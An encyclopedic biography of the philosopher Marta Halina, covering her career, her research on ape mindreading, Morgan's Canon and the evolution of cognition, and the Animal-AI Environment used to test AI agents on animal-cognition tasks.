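# Marta Halina: career, research and views on animal and artificial minds

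## Education, appointments and teaching

Marta Halina is a philosopher of cognitive science and Professor of Philosophy of Science at the University of Cambridge. Halina writes about the minds of animals and, more recently, about artificial intelligence (AI). Both lines of work ask what evidence justifies a psychological attribution, which is a claim that an animal or a machine has some mental state or ability, such as a belief, insight or awareness. Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they watch behaviour, such as a chimpanzee reaching for a banana or a program passing a test, and infer what produced it. Often the same behaviour fits two or more rival explanations, which philosophers call underdetermination.

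Most of the animal cases come from comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across species. Halina's early work dealt with one such ability, mindreading or "theory of mind", which Halina defines in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* as attributing mental states to other agents. For example, a child who works out that a parent cannot see the toy behind the sofa is mindreading.

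Two kinds of explanation also recur throughout the work. An intentional explanation explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs, goals and other mental states. For example, the chimpanzee hid its hand because it wanted the banana and thought its rival was watching. A mechanistic explanation explains behaviour by the system's parts, their activities and their organisation. For the chimpanzee, this would mean tracing the brain circuits that turned what it saw into a reach. Someone can offer both kinds of explanation for the same act.

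### Training

Halina received a BA in philosophy and a BS in ecology, evolution and behavior from the University of Minnesota in 2006, both summa cum laude, according to the curriculum vitae in the doctoral dissertation *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Great Ape Social Cognition* (Halina, 2013). In 2010, Halina was second of seven authors on an ecology paper about the plant communities of Minnesota's oak savanna.

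The doctoral programme at the University of California, San Diego, combined philosophy with science studies and required students to do an internship in a scientific or technological field. Halina traces an interest in primate cognition to that internship. Halina's conference talks in 2008 and 2009 were still about how scientists had modelled aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce.

Halina then went to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig on a Fulbright scholarship for 2009–10, to work with the comparative psychologists Michael Tomasello, Josep Call and Katja Liebal. By Halina's account, the dissertation's positions began to form there, as did an appreciation of how much work it takes to study ape minds and a concern about how people interpret the results. Halina spent the last year of the doctorate, 2012–13, as a visiting fellow at the Minnesota Center for Philosophy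 of Science and received the PhD in Philosophy (Science Studies) in 2013. William Bechtel, a leading writer on mechanistic explanation, chaired the committee, and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright co-chaired it.

### The dissertation

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Thirty years later Call and Tomasello reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees understand some of others' mental states, including goals, intentions and perceptions. In the first half of her dissertation, Halina defends that conclusion against a small group of critics around the psychologist Daniel Povinelli.

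A 2006 experiment by Melis and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. An experimenter sits in a booth guarding two pieces of banana. A chimpanzee outside can reach one piece through an opaque tunnel and the other through a transparent one. The booth hides the experimenter while the chimpanzee reaches, so the animal cannot simply react to what the person does. Chimpanzees should prefer the opaque tunnel if they take account of what others can see, and otherwise have no preference. Halina reports mainly positive results across experiments of this kind.

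Povinelli and the other critics accept that chimpanzees behave this way but doubt that the behaviour shows mindreading. A chimpanzee might have learned or evolved a rule that links an opaque barrier in front of a rival's eyes to the rival's failure to react. Such a rule covers only things the animal can observe, yet it predicts the same choice of tunnel as mindreading does. The critics argue that psychologists have no evidence of mindreading until an experiment excludes such a rule.

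Halina first replies by applying that standard to the critics' own proposals. In their preferred test, an animal learns first-hand that a certain situation produces a certain experience, for example that a particular transparent barrier distorts the size of whatever lies behind it. The researcher then checks whether the animal expects a competitor on the far side of such a barrier to misjudge size too. Halina argues that an animal could also pass this test by following behavioural rules. Halina gives an example of such a rule for a related design, which tests what one animal thinks another knows or believes. The rule is that an agent will choose the container that received the better reward while that agent was present.

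If even the best attempts fail, Halina suspects that the demand itself is at fault. The philosopher Carl Hempel described a "theoretician's dilemma" in which, once a theory's unobservable terms capture a regularity among observable things, anyone can restate the regularity without those terms, so they look unnecessary. Hempel thought scientists should reject the dilemma and judge theories by their epistemic virtues, and Halina recommends the same for mindreading. The behaviour-rules hypothesis does badly on that measure because it makes no novel predictions. Its defenders have to wait for the result of a mindreading experiment and then write a rule that fits.

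This argument works well against the demand for a decisive experiment, but it does less to show that apes mindread. A hypothesis that no test can exclude may still be true, and Halina says outright that animals may reason by behavioural rules. The evidence for mindreading has to come from experiments across many different settings, in which researchers change only what another agent can see and check whether the ape's behaviour changes too. A critic can always explain the results with a longer list of rules. How convincing that explanation is depends on how much weight one gives to predicting results in advance relative to explaining them afterwards. The same disagreement returns in Halina's later work.

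The second half of the dissertation is about pointing. People often point to direct someone's gaze, and if apes understand seeing, perhaps they do too. Halina found almost no studies of the question and blamed the field's habit of classifying every point as either a demand or a statement. With Liebal and Tomasello, Halina therefore tested chimpanzees and bonobos. Earlier studies had shown that apes stop gesturing once a gesture has achieved its goal and continue when it has not. An ape that points at grapes only to direct a person's gaze should therefore stop when the person looks at them and keep pointing when the person doesn't. Instead, the apes pointed for longer when the person looked. Halina concluded that apes do not point solely to direct attention. They may want the person to fetch the food, or both to look at it and to fetch it, and the experiment could not separate these two possibilities.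 The result is modest and slightly awkward for Halina's preceding argument that apes understand seeing, but the two claims are compatible because an animal can understand what others see without using that knowledge when it points.

### Appointments

Halina's first post after her doctorate was a McDonnell Postdoctoral Fellowship at Washington University in St. Louis, according to the *Placement History* of UC San Diego's Department of Philosophy. The fellowship belongs to the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology Program, a part of Washington University's philosophy department in which philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists share courses, colloquia and research groups. According to the advertisement for the 2013–14 post, PhilJobs' *McDonnell Postdoctoral Fellowship* (2012), a fellow would teach two philosophy courses a year, give two or three public lectures, do independent research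 and help run the programme. Anna Alexandrova, another of Cartwright's doctoral students and now Halina's colleague at Cambridge, had earlier taken the same route through St. Louis.

Halina moved to Cambridge in 2014 to join the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, although the previous post had been advertised with a strong chance of a second year. Halina started there as a lecturer in the philosophy of psychology and cognitive science, and the title later became University Associate Professor in the Philosophy of Cognitive Science. While at the department, Halina also became a programme director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

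In June 2025, Cambridge's General Board recommended Halina for promotion to a Professorship (Grade 11), the lower of the university's two professorial grades, from 1 October (*Report of the General Board*, Cambridge University Reporter, 2025). Ten of the sixteen applicants at that grade in the humanities and social sciences succeeded. The board published the names before agreeing the new chairs' titles. By April 2026, Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science listed Halina as Professor of Philosophy of Science, with philosophy of cognitive science as the field. Selwyn College's profile *Professor Marta Halina* gave the same title in August 2026.

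Many web pages give Halina other titles because they date from earlier stages of the career. The department's site for its master's course in health, medicine and society still has a biography that calls Halina an associate professor. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page, *Marta Halina*, gives the title as "University Lecturer", and the San Diego placement list gives "Lecturer". IAI's speaker page, *Marta Halina*, gives the correct rank but places the chair in the philosophy of cognitive sciences, which is Halina's field and was the subject of the previous post.

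### Teaching and supervision

Before Cambridge, Halina taught a general biology laboratory at Minnesota, then writing courses on sustainability and on animals at San Diego, and a course of Halina's own in the philosophy of mind in 2012. As a teaching assistant at San Diego, Halina also covered biomedical ethics and contemporary moral issues.

In March 2025 the University of Cambridge gave Halina a Pilkington Prize, an award for excellence in teaching that Sir Alastair Pilkington endowed in 1994. According to the citation, printed by Selwyn College (2025), the department had no dedicated teaching on the philosophy of cognitive science, comparative cognition or AI before Halina arrived. Halina added 48 hours of lectures and 8 of seminars, with seven new courses, which is a large addition for one lecturer. The citation credits Halina with having "almost single-handedly overhauled" the undergraduate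 degree in history and philosophy of science. Its claim that Cambridge is now among the foremost places in the world for these subjects is less certain than the hours and courses, because prize citations are written to praise.

The citation also credits Halina with leading a major restructuring of the MPhil, the department's master's degree, and introducing a module called AI in Healthcare, which it describes as very popular. It commends Halina's early use of new classroom technology, well before the pandemic moved teaching online, and concern for diversity and equality. According to the yearly records of Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, Halina and the historian Staffan Müller-Wille jointly managed its MPhil in history and philosophy of science and medicine in 2021–22, when it enrolled 32 students. Halina was later senior examiner for the separate MPhil in health,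 medicine and society in 2023–24 and 2024–25.

According to Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, Halina supervises the doctoral student Scott Partington, of Queens' College, whose thesis is on the origins and emergence of norms. Halina also supervises a doctoral student at Hughes Hall, whose advisor is the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. That student's project is about how machine learning affects knowledge and moral responsibility when scientists and public bodies rely on it, including the role of values in scientific judgement.

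### College, editorial and other service

Halina is a Fellow of Selwyn College, Cambridge, where she is also Study Skills Tutor and Director of Studies in History and Philosophy of Science. A director of studies oversees the academic progress of a college's undergraduates in one subject. Halina held that role in 2021–22, Thomas McClelland took over for a year, and Halina had returned to it by 2023–24.

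Halina became an associate editor of the journal *Philosophy of Science* in January 2023, according to the *Annual Report for 2022-23* of Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. Halina still held the position in 2025, according to the department's *Annual Report 2023-2025*, and that year also served on the programme committees for the Philosophy of AI group's conference and the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's conference. Halina and Chang run a seminar series in the department called "Coffee with Scientists".

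The same report covers the end of a five-year project on the evolution of cognition and the publication of Halina's book *Animal Minds* in 2024. It also lists an interview she gave in 2025 for a Science Museum film on artificial intelligence, and a summer school on "Cognition Across the Tree of Life" that she led that year with the philosopher Susana Monsó at Fudan University in Shanghai.

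## Research on animal minds and how cognition evolved

Halina's doctorate took up the dispute over ape mindreading. The dispute concerns experiments like one that Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues published in 2000. Two chimpanzees, one dominant over the other, faced each other across a room that held two pieces of food. One piece lay in the open, and the other lay behind a small barrier where only the subordinate could see it. A dominant chimpanzee usually takes any food it can see. The subordinates went for the hidden piece more often than the one in the open.

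The subordinate may have worked out that its rival couldn't see the hidden food and so wouldn't go for it. Or it may have followed a rule that dominants take whatever is in their direct line of gaze, which a barrier blocks. Both explanations predict the same choice. *Snipping or Editing?*, a paper on the role of simplicity in this debate, describes each as a chain. In the mindreading chain, the subordinate forms a belief about the dominant's behaviour, then a belief about the dominant's mind, and then acts. The behaviour-reading chain leaves out the belief about the mind.

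### The logical problem

Povinelli and fellow critics such as Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn argue that experiments of this kind cannot provide evidence of mindreading even in principle, an objection philosophers call the "logical problem". An ape cannot observe a mental state, so it must infer one from an observable situation (*s*), such as open eyes and a clear view. To pass a test by mindreading, it must know that *s* leads to a mental state in the other animal (*c*), and that *c* leads to a certain behaviour (*b*). But then it also knows that *s* leads to *b*, which is enough to pass without considering *c*. More experiments don't help, because each one also includes an observable situation from which the ape could predict the behaviour.

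However, a long list of separate rules looks contrived. The philosopher Robert Lurz offers a simpler explanation of many of the results, in which chimpanzees track only the direct line of gaze.

In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015), Halina replies to Povinelli and Penn that their argument counts against every mindreader. People also infer mental states from what they observe, so anyone could redescribe human mindreading as a set of rules about observable things. Halina calls this the mind reader's dilemma. It applies Hempel's dilemma, which Halina had already used in the dissertation, to the ape's theorising instead of the scientist's.

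If no single experiment can exclude behaviour-reading, the evidence has to come from many experiments together. Halina uses Penn and Povinelli's own definition, on which a mindreader has an internal variable that reliably varies with another's mental state. Researchers can test for this with two methods that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. In the method of difference, they change what someone can see, keep everything else as constant as they can, and check whether the ape's behaviour changes. Something observable always changes too, such as the angle of a head, so they add the method of agreement and produce the same mental state in many different ways. Chimpanzees treat a person as unable to see food when the person faces away, has closed eyes or sits behind an opaque barrier. If those situations have nothing in common except that the person can't see, the chimpanzees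 are probably tracking whether the person can see.

Apes can fail to meet these standards, and for a while researchers thought they had. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees were mostly insensitive to whether a person could see them, and most of the field accepted the result. But the chimpanzees in this study had to choose which of two people to beg from, an unfamiliar task that took hundreds of training trials. When Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested apes with one person at a time in 2004, the apes did better.

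The reply succeeds against Povinelli and Penn, because a test that no possible mindreader could pass is not a test of mindreading. Lurz's proposal is harder to answer. Halina concedes that a single observable cue common to all the experiments would undermine the evidence, but argues that researchers have controlled for such cues. Some experiments varied where a competitor had looked in the past, and the tunnel experiment by Melis and colleagues depended on where a person could look. Lurz's rule would therefore have to cover lines of gaze that exist, used to exist or might exist. Such a rule is close to a description of what another animal can see, which makes it unclear how the two hypotheses differ.

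Halina's main example is whether apes know which objects another individual can see, but Halina thinks the reply to the logical problem applies to all research on mindreading. The remaining dispute is partly about definitions. Halina acknowledges that the definition borrowed from Penn and Povinelli is minimal. It won't satisfy theorists who reserve "mindreading" for animals that can think about a representation as a representation.

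Halina describes a consensus among comparative psychologists that apes understand some mental states. But Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes a research programme that "seems to be in trouble", in which many enthusiasts have become sceptics and methods have become more limited since 2000. Halina's argument depends on variety among the experiments, so it matters whether Heyes is right about the methods.

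### What apes want when they point

Halina's own experiment on pointing, which began in her dissertation, was also hard to interpret. Halina, Liebal and Tomasello started with 18 chimpanzees and 5 bonobos in Leipzig (*The goal of ape pointing*, 2018). Thirteen pointed reliably in a pretest, and nine chimpanzees and three bonobos went on to the main test. Five grapes hung where the ape could see them but the experimenter had to lean forward to see them. Each trial lasted two minutes. When the ape pointed at the grapes, the experimenter either looked at them and handed one over, looked at them and did nothing else, or looked at the wrong spot.

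Halina had already reported in the dissertation that the apes pointed for longer when the experimenter looked at the grapes (about 25 seconds per trial) than when the experimenter looked elsewhere (about 18 seconds), though they received no grapes in either case. If the experimenter's gaze had no effect, a difference this large in points aimed at the grapes would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.016). The difference appeared from the first trial, and nine of the twelve apes showed it. This counts against the idea that apes point only to direct attention. It also counts against the idea that they point only to ask for food, because an ape doing that should not care where the experimenter looks if it gets no food either way.

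Halina and colleagues favour one of the two explanations that the dissertation left open, that the apes wanted the person both to look and to hand over the food. An ape would then have reason to persist with a person who looked, because that person had already done part of what it wanted, while a person who looked at the wrong spot would seem unlikely to help. Two other findings fit this explanation. The apes spent more time away from the window in their second session with the person who looked at the wrong spot. In 92% of the trials where the experimenter handed over grapes, the apes stopped pointing once the last grape had gone.

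However, the effect appeared only in how long the apes pointed, not in how many times they pointed, which was the measure earlier studies had used. The researchers had a reason to prefer duration, since the apes pointed through a mesh and had to withdraw a finger and start again to adjust their aim. But the result came from twelve animals and depends on the choice of measure, so it needs replication. It also doesn't settle the mindreading dispute, because an ape could have learned that people who are facing it tend to give it food.

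### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

When the evidence fits several explanations, what scientists conclude depends largely on which one they accept by default. Penn and Povinelli call behaviour-reading the "null hypothesis" and say researchers must therefore rule it out first. Bausman and Halina (2018) argue in *Not Null Enough* that this appeals to the authority of statistics without using the reasoning behind it.

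Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug improves memory. Memory scores also vary with age, education and other factors, so the researchers assign people to groups at random and use the spread of scores within each group to estimate how big a difference those factors alone could produce between groups. The null hypothesis is that the difference between the groups is no bigger than that. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of rejecting a true null and a 20% risk of keeping a false one. Bausman and Halina think this asymmetry makes sense because the null describes noise that the researchers already know about and have measured. Researchers who fail to reject it usually conclude that they found nothing, not that they have shown the null to be true.

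Behaviour-reading is a rival theory about what goes on in an ape's head, not a statistical null hypothesis, and its supporters bring it in after the statistics are done. The statistical nulls in mindreading experiments concern things like the order of trials and the placing of the food. Everyone agrees that apes can learn from cues, but researchers dispute whether apes have the exact rules needed to explain each experiment. Bausman and Halina call a default hypothesis like this a "pseudo-null" and find another in ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory explains how common different species are through chance, immigration and the appearance of new species, and leaves out competitive differences between them. Hubbell puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks those differences matter.

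This removes one reason for preferring behaviour-reading but gives none for preferring mindreading. Bausman and Halina accept that there may be better arguments for the sceptics' hypothesis. A sceptic could drop the word "null" and argue that scientists should prefer the lower or simpler explanation, which is how many people read Morgan's Canon.

### Morgan's Canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. His dog shows why someone might want such a rule. The dog first lifted a gate's latch with its head by accident, and gradually learned to open the gate this way. Someone who saw only the finished trick could think the dog understood latches.

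Defenders of the Canon say that people are quick to see human thoughts in animals, and that a rule that pushes the other way corrects this bias. The rule also makes researchers design controls for trial-and-error learning. Morgan also argued that evolution can make the minds of different species very different, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar thinking. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* recommends the Canon as a research strategy and quotes Morgan's later clarification that researchers may explain behaviour by a higher process when they have independent evidence that the animal has it. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, repeats another author's description of the Canon as "the most awesome weapon in animal psychology" and expects some psychologists to be surprised that philosophers now call it illegitimate.

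Halina (2026) points out in *Morgan's Canon* that "simple" has several meanings, which can conflict. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so the account with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that both inherited the ability to reason about causes. But that account gives chimpanzees more mental processes than one in which they only learn associations. Halina therefore rejects the Canon as a general rule but accepts it where researchers already know that a species has the simpler ability. Associative learning, the learning of links between events or between actions and their outcomes, occurs in nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as honeybees and cuttlefish, so it can make sense to rule it out first in those animals.

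In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022), Halina argues that success on standard tests of causal reasoning can be explained by a powerful form of associative learning, which the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka named "unlimited associative learning". An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features and then build further learning on what it has learned. If Halina is right, a researcher who follows even the restricted Canon could not conclude from these tests that such an animal reasons about causes.

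Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that associative learning is the general process behind animal intelligence, which Lind and Vinken discuss. Halina thinks researchers should stop treating this hypothesis as the default, propose a wider range of alternatives, and study animals' errors, biases and limits as well as their successes. Two animals might solve the same puzzle in different ways, but they would then be less likely to make the same mistakes.

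Computer models can suggest new hypotheses about animal behaviour. A scrub jay that hides food while another bird watches often comes back later and moves it. The jay may be reasoning about what the watcher knows, or it may have learned that watchers tend to steal. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, describes a simulated jay, built by Elske van der Vaart and colleagues, that did neither but still behaved like real jays. Being near another bird raised its stress, and stress made it hide food more often. Modelling doesn't always narrow the possible explanations, though. Johanni Brea and colleagues built two models of memory in food-hiding birds, one that replayed past experiences and one that didn't, and both matched the real birds.

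Halina also helped to survey whether scientists use the Canon in the way its critics assume, in Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues' *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025). Halina gives the sample as over 200 comparative psychologists, while Voudouris and colleagues, citing the survey as a manuscript, counted 319 animal behaviour researchers. Halina reports as the main finding that scientists don't seem to think of the Canon as separating associative from cognitive explanations, although published discussions often do. In *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology* (2025), Voudouris goes further and argues that this distinction is an artefact of how psychologists come up with hypotheses.

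*Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, concludes that researchers still value the Canon but apply it less dogmatically than they used to. One survey can't show a change over time, but an earlier one points to similar attitudes. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a 2021 survey of 210 researchers, over 70% agreed that the Canon is important for interpreting experiments, and many of those who commented warned against applying it blindly. These answers weaken objections to a rigid Canon, because few scientists may follow it that way. They can't show whether applying it flexibly leads to better conclusions, and a rule that each researcher interprets differently is hard to test.

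### *Animal Minds*

Comparative cognition covers many animals besides apes. Halina's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, opens with parrots that use statistical inference, jays that fall for magic tricks and bumblebees that may be conscious. Halina's short book *Animal Minds* (2024) focuses on whether animals reason about things they cannot observe, such as forces and other minds.

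In the book, Halina explains how researchers design experiments on this question and argues that, although their methods have strengths, the results often fit several hypotheses. Halina supports signature testing, in which researchers look for the distinctive pattern of successes and failures that a particular mental process would produce. This develops the advice in the 2022 paper. It should help, though supporters of a rival theory can sometimes adjust it to predict the same failures.

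Halina also recommends drawing more on neuroscience and biology. Behaviour alone may not distinguish two mechanisms, but one might need a kind of circuit that the animal doesn't have. To use this evidence, researchers need some account of which kinds of nervous system make which kinds of cognition possible.

### Major transitions in the evolution of cognition

Halina worked on such an account for five years with Andrew Barron, a biologist who studies insect brains, and the philosopher Colin Klein. Voudouris and colleagues describe the Major Transitions Project as an attempt to bring together computational biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists to explain how cognition evolved.

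In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein identify the major transitions in cognitive evolution by changes in how nervous systems are organised. They count a change as a major transition if it alters what can evolve afterwards. Natural selection might favour a new arrangement of neurons just because it is more efficient or more robust, and that arrangement might then make possible kinds of cognition that the old one could not support. Other writers have identified the major steps by the appearance of new abilities, such as unlimited associative learning in Ginsburg and Jablonka's account.

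They propose five transitions. One produced recurrent nervous systems, in which signals loop back so that earlier activity affects how the animal processes what comes next. Another produced laminated nervous systems, which have circuits arranged in layers. An advantage of this approach is that researchers don't first have to decide whether a bee or an octopus really has some human-like ability. However, they need separate evidence to link an animal's wiring to its abilities.

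In 2025 Barron, Halina and Klein's project tested part of that link with artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple connected units. The networks had to learn artificial grammars, or sets of rules for ordering symbols, from examples. Recurrent connections helped networks learn complex grammars, as expected from the proposal, but layering did not.

An earlier study by other researchers, *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), also favours recurrence, on a different measure. It compared recurrent networks with feedforward ones, in which signals travel in only one direction. The recurrent networks behaved more like human learners whatever the type of grammar. The researchers warn against extending the result to natural language, because artificial grammars don't capture everything about natural ones.

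The layering result is harder to interpret. Layers may matter less than Barron, Halina and Klein proposed, or they may help with tasks unrelated to grammar. Trained networks also differ greatly from evolved brains. The experiment shows that recurrence can bring a new ability, but not that it did so in the ancestors of living animals. To show that, biologists would have to compare species whose nervous systems differ in recurrence and find that their abilities differ as the networks' did.

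## The Leverhulme Centre and the Animal-AI tests

Halina was comparing animals with artificial systems well before the grammar experiment, through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The Centre studies how people can make the best of AI as it develops. According to the philosopher Huw Price in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, it opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust.

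Halina's programme there, Kinds of Intelligence, studies machines, humans and other animals together. Its ultimate aim, according to the *Kinds of intelligence* page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is to map the space of possible intelligences, biological, artificial or hybrid. The Centre expects this map to improve predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and to improve assessments of its benefits and risks. A map of abilities could show forecasters what machines still lack, but not how quickly machines will gain those abilities.

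### Halina's role and collaborators

Halina co-founded the programme, according to the University of Cambridge's *A New 'Periodic Table'?*. A biography on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis website, from Halina's time as a lecturer, lists Halina as Project Director. The University of Cambridge's page for the programme, which has a staff list that fits the years 2017 to 2020, uses the title Programme Director. Halina still had that title as an associate professor, according to Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence now lists Halina as a Senior Research Fellow and Henry Shevlin and John Burden as the programme's co-directors. It is unclear exactly when they took over.

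Shevlin, a philosopher of AI, came to Cambridge in 2017 and was a postdoctoral researcher in the programme under Halina. Google DeepMind appointed Shevlin to a new "Philosopher" post from May 2026, to work on machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for AGI. Shevlin planned to stay at the Centre part-time, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*.

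Most of Halina's joint work on machines concerns the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena for testing AI agents with experiments from animal research. She announced a competition in the arena in 2019 with Matthew Crosby and Benjamin Beyret of Imperial College London. The psychologist Lucy Cheke, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure AI abilities, helped develop the arena and its tests. Konstantinos Voudouris led both a comparison of AI agents with children and the arena's later update.

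Halina also led a project on creative intelligence, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It began from the common criticism that the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, leaves out creative thinking. According to the foundation's *Creative Intelligence* page, the team set out to describe creativity along several dimensions, so that researchers could compare animals with machines without using human creativity as the standard. Its members included the philosophers Adrian Currie and Rachael Brown, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

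### The draft "Kinds of Intelligence"

*Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina's draft of a short book from 2021 or later, treats intelligence as a whole in a similar way. She argues against what she calls the Standard View. On this view, intelligent animals cope with new situations because they can imagine, plan and reason about causes, while other animals rely on innate programs or associations learned by trial and error, and their behaviour fails when circumstances change.

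The usual example is a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of its burrow while it checks inside. In the standard telling, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, and the wasp dragged it back and went in to check again. This happened forty times in a row. Halina says even this story appears to be a myth.

Halina mainly argues that innate mechanisms and associative learning often produce flexible behaviour. A newly hatched chick tends to approach things that have face-like features and move like animals, and then learns what its own mother looks like. In a 2016 experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik, ducklings saw pairs of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour, and later preferred new pairs with the relation they had seen first. Their inborn tendency to follow whatever they saw first had let them apply an abstract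 relation to new objects, which, on the Standard View, only an intelligent animal should be able to do.

On associative learning, Halina draws on the philosopher Mike Dacey, who points out that models of association leave out most of the mechanism, so a simple model is not evidence of a simple process in the brain. Research on people also suggests that the process may not be simple. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues found in 2009 that associative learning helped predict general intelligence even after they accounted for working memory and processing speed.

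A defender of the Standard View could reply that "associative learning" was only meant to cover simple conditioning, not the powerful form Halina has in mind. Halina answers that they would have to say what makes the powerful form too different or too complex to count. This is reasonable, but a defender might be able to do it. It is also unclear how many people hold the whole view. Daniel Dennett, one of Halina's main examples, thinks that most animals can learn by association but takes no position on which of them, if any, can do nothing more.

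Halina concludes that "intelligence" is an umbrella term, useful for pointing to a broad area of research but too general for detailed work. The opposing view treats intelligence as one measurable quantity. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a single score, which adds up how well an agent would do in every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. Psychologists believe in one quantity because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

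Halina starts from a definition of intelligence close to Legg and Hutter's, so the disagreement is about whether that definition yields a single useful score. A correlation found in people doesn't show that the same scale fits chicks, wasps and computer programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the best human players at Go but can't transfer its skill to a non-standard version of the game, and a single score would hide this. A single score does let researchers rank systems and track progress, which an umbrella term can't do. Halina proposes instead that researchers check causal claims within one species at a time, describe intelligent behaviour along several dimensions, and look for the signature of a process rather than for success. Halina does not appear to have published the draft, though the advice about signatures reappears in *Animal Minds*.

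### How the Animal-AI Environment works

In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the arena because developers usually tested AI agents on tasks much like those used in training. To illustrate the problem, they trained an agent on one type of maze. It solved 99% of new mazes of that type, but only 78% of slightly larger ones and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained among randomly placed walls and never in a maze, solved only 64% of the first type but 39% of the circular ones, almost as many as the first agent. The first agent's 99% score therefore came largely from familiarity with one type of maze.

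The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version in which the ball can look like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, to appeal to children. An AI agent usually receives an image of what is in front of it. At each step it can move forwards, backwards or neither, and turn six degrees left, right or neither, which gives nine possible actions.

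Researchers fill the arena with objects from a small set. Walls and tunnels can be opaque or transparent, and the agent can climb ramps and push boxes and blocks. Green and yellow balls stand for food and add points, and a green ball also ends the test. A red zone takes away a point and ends the test, while an orange zone drains points as long as the agent stays in it. Every step also lowers the agent's score slightly, to imitate the hunger that makes a laboratory animal look for food quickly.

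To turn an animal experiment into a task, a researcher rebuilds the apparatus from these objects and lists their positions and sizes in a text file. The researcher also sets a time limit and a pass mark and makes variants, for example with a different starting position. Before an experiment starts, an animal is already able to move around and motivated to find food, but an AI agent may not be. Developers therefore get a practice arena with the same objects, where an agent can learn to steer and push things before the test.

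One set of tasks tests object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that have gone out of sight. Experimenters have tested this in infants, apes and parrots by hiding rewards in cups. In the arena, the software holds the agent still while a green ball drops behind a blue wall. When the agent can move again, it can no longer see any green. An agent that has kept track of the ball should go round the wall, but one that has only learned to head for green has nothing to aim at.

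Suppose the ball is worth 1 point, the time limit is 250 steps and the pass mark is 0.5. The agent loses 1/250 of a point per step. If it reaches the ball after 100 steps, it scores 1 − 100/250 = 0.6 and passes. If it wanders and finds the ball by luck after 150 steps, it scores 0.4 and fails.

An agent could also pass by going behind any wall it meets. A researcher can check for this by adding a second wall and varying which one hides the ball. An agent that chooses at random then goes to the wrong wall about half the time. According to Voudouris and colleagues, there are now over 12,000 such tasks for object permanence alone.

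### Results so far

The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that began in 2019, used 300 tasks with three variants each, or 900 in all. The tasks covered ten levels, from finding food in the open to using tools, and the organisers kept them secret until the competition ended. Over 60 teams entered, mostly with agents that used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. At the halfway point the best agents scored around 40%, and Beyret and colleagues put human performance close to 100%.

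Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) made the first direct comparison with people in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. They gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their scores with those of 30 agents from the competition. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing the better of two rewards, and the children did better on the other eight levels. On five levels, including object permanence, no agent's average reached the pass mark. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, but tool use was hard for both groups.

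The children had twice as long per task, to allow for slower reactions, and played at home without supervision. These differences make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the gap was much larger on some levels than on others.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues published the update in a journal in February 2025, with results for Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. They trained it for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, then tested it on all 900 variants. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. This is a weak result, because the agents in the competition had never seen the tasks.

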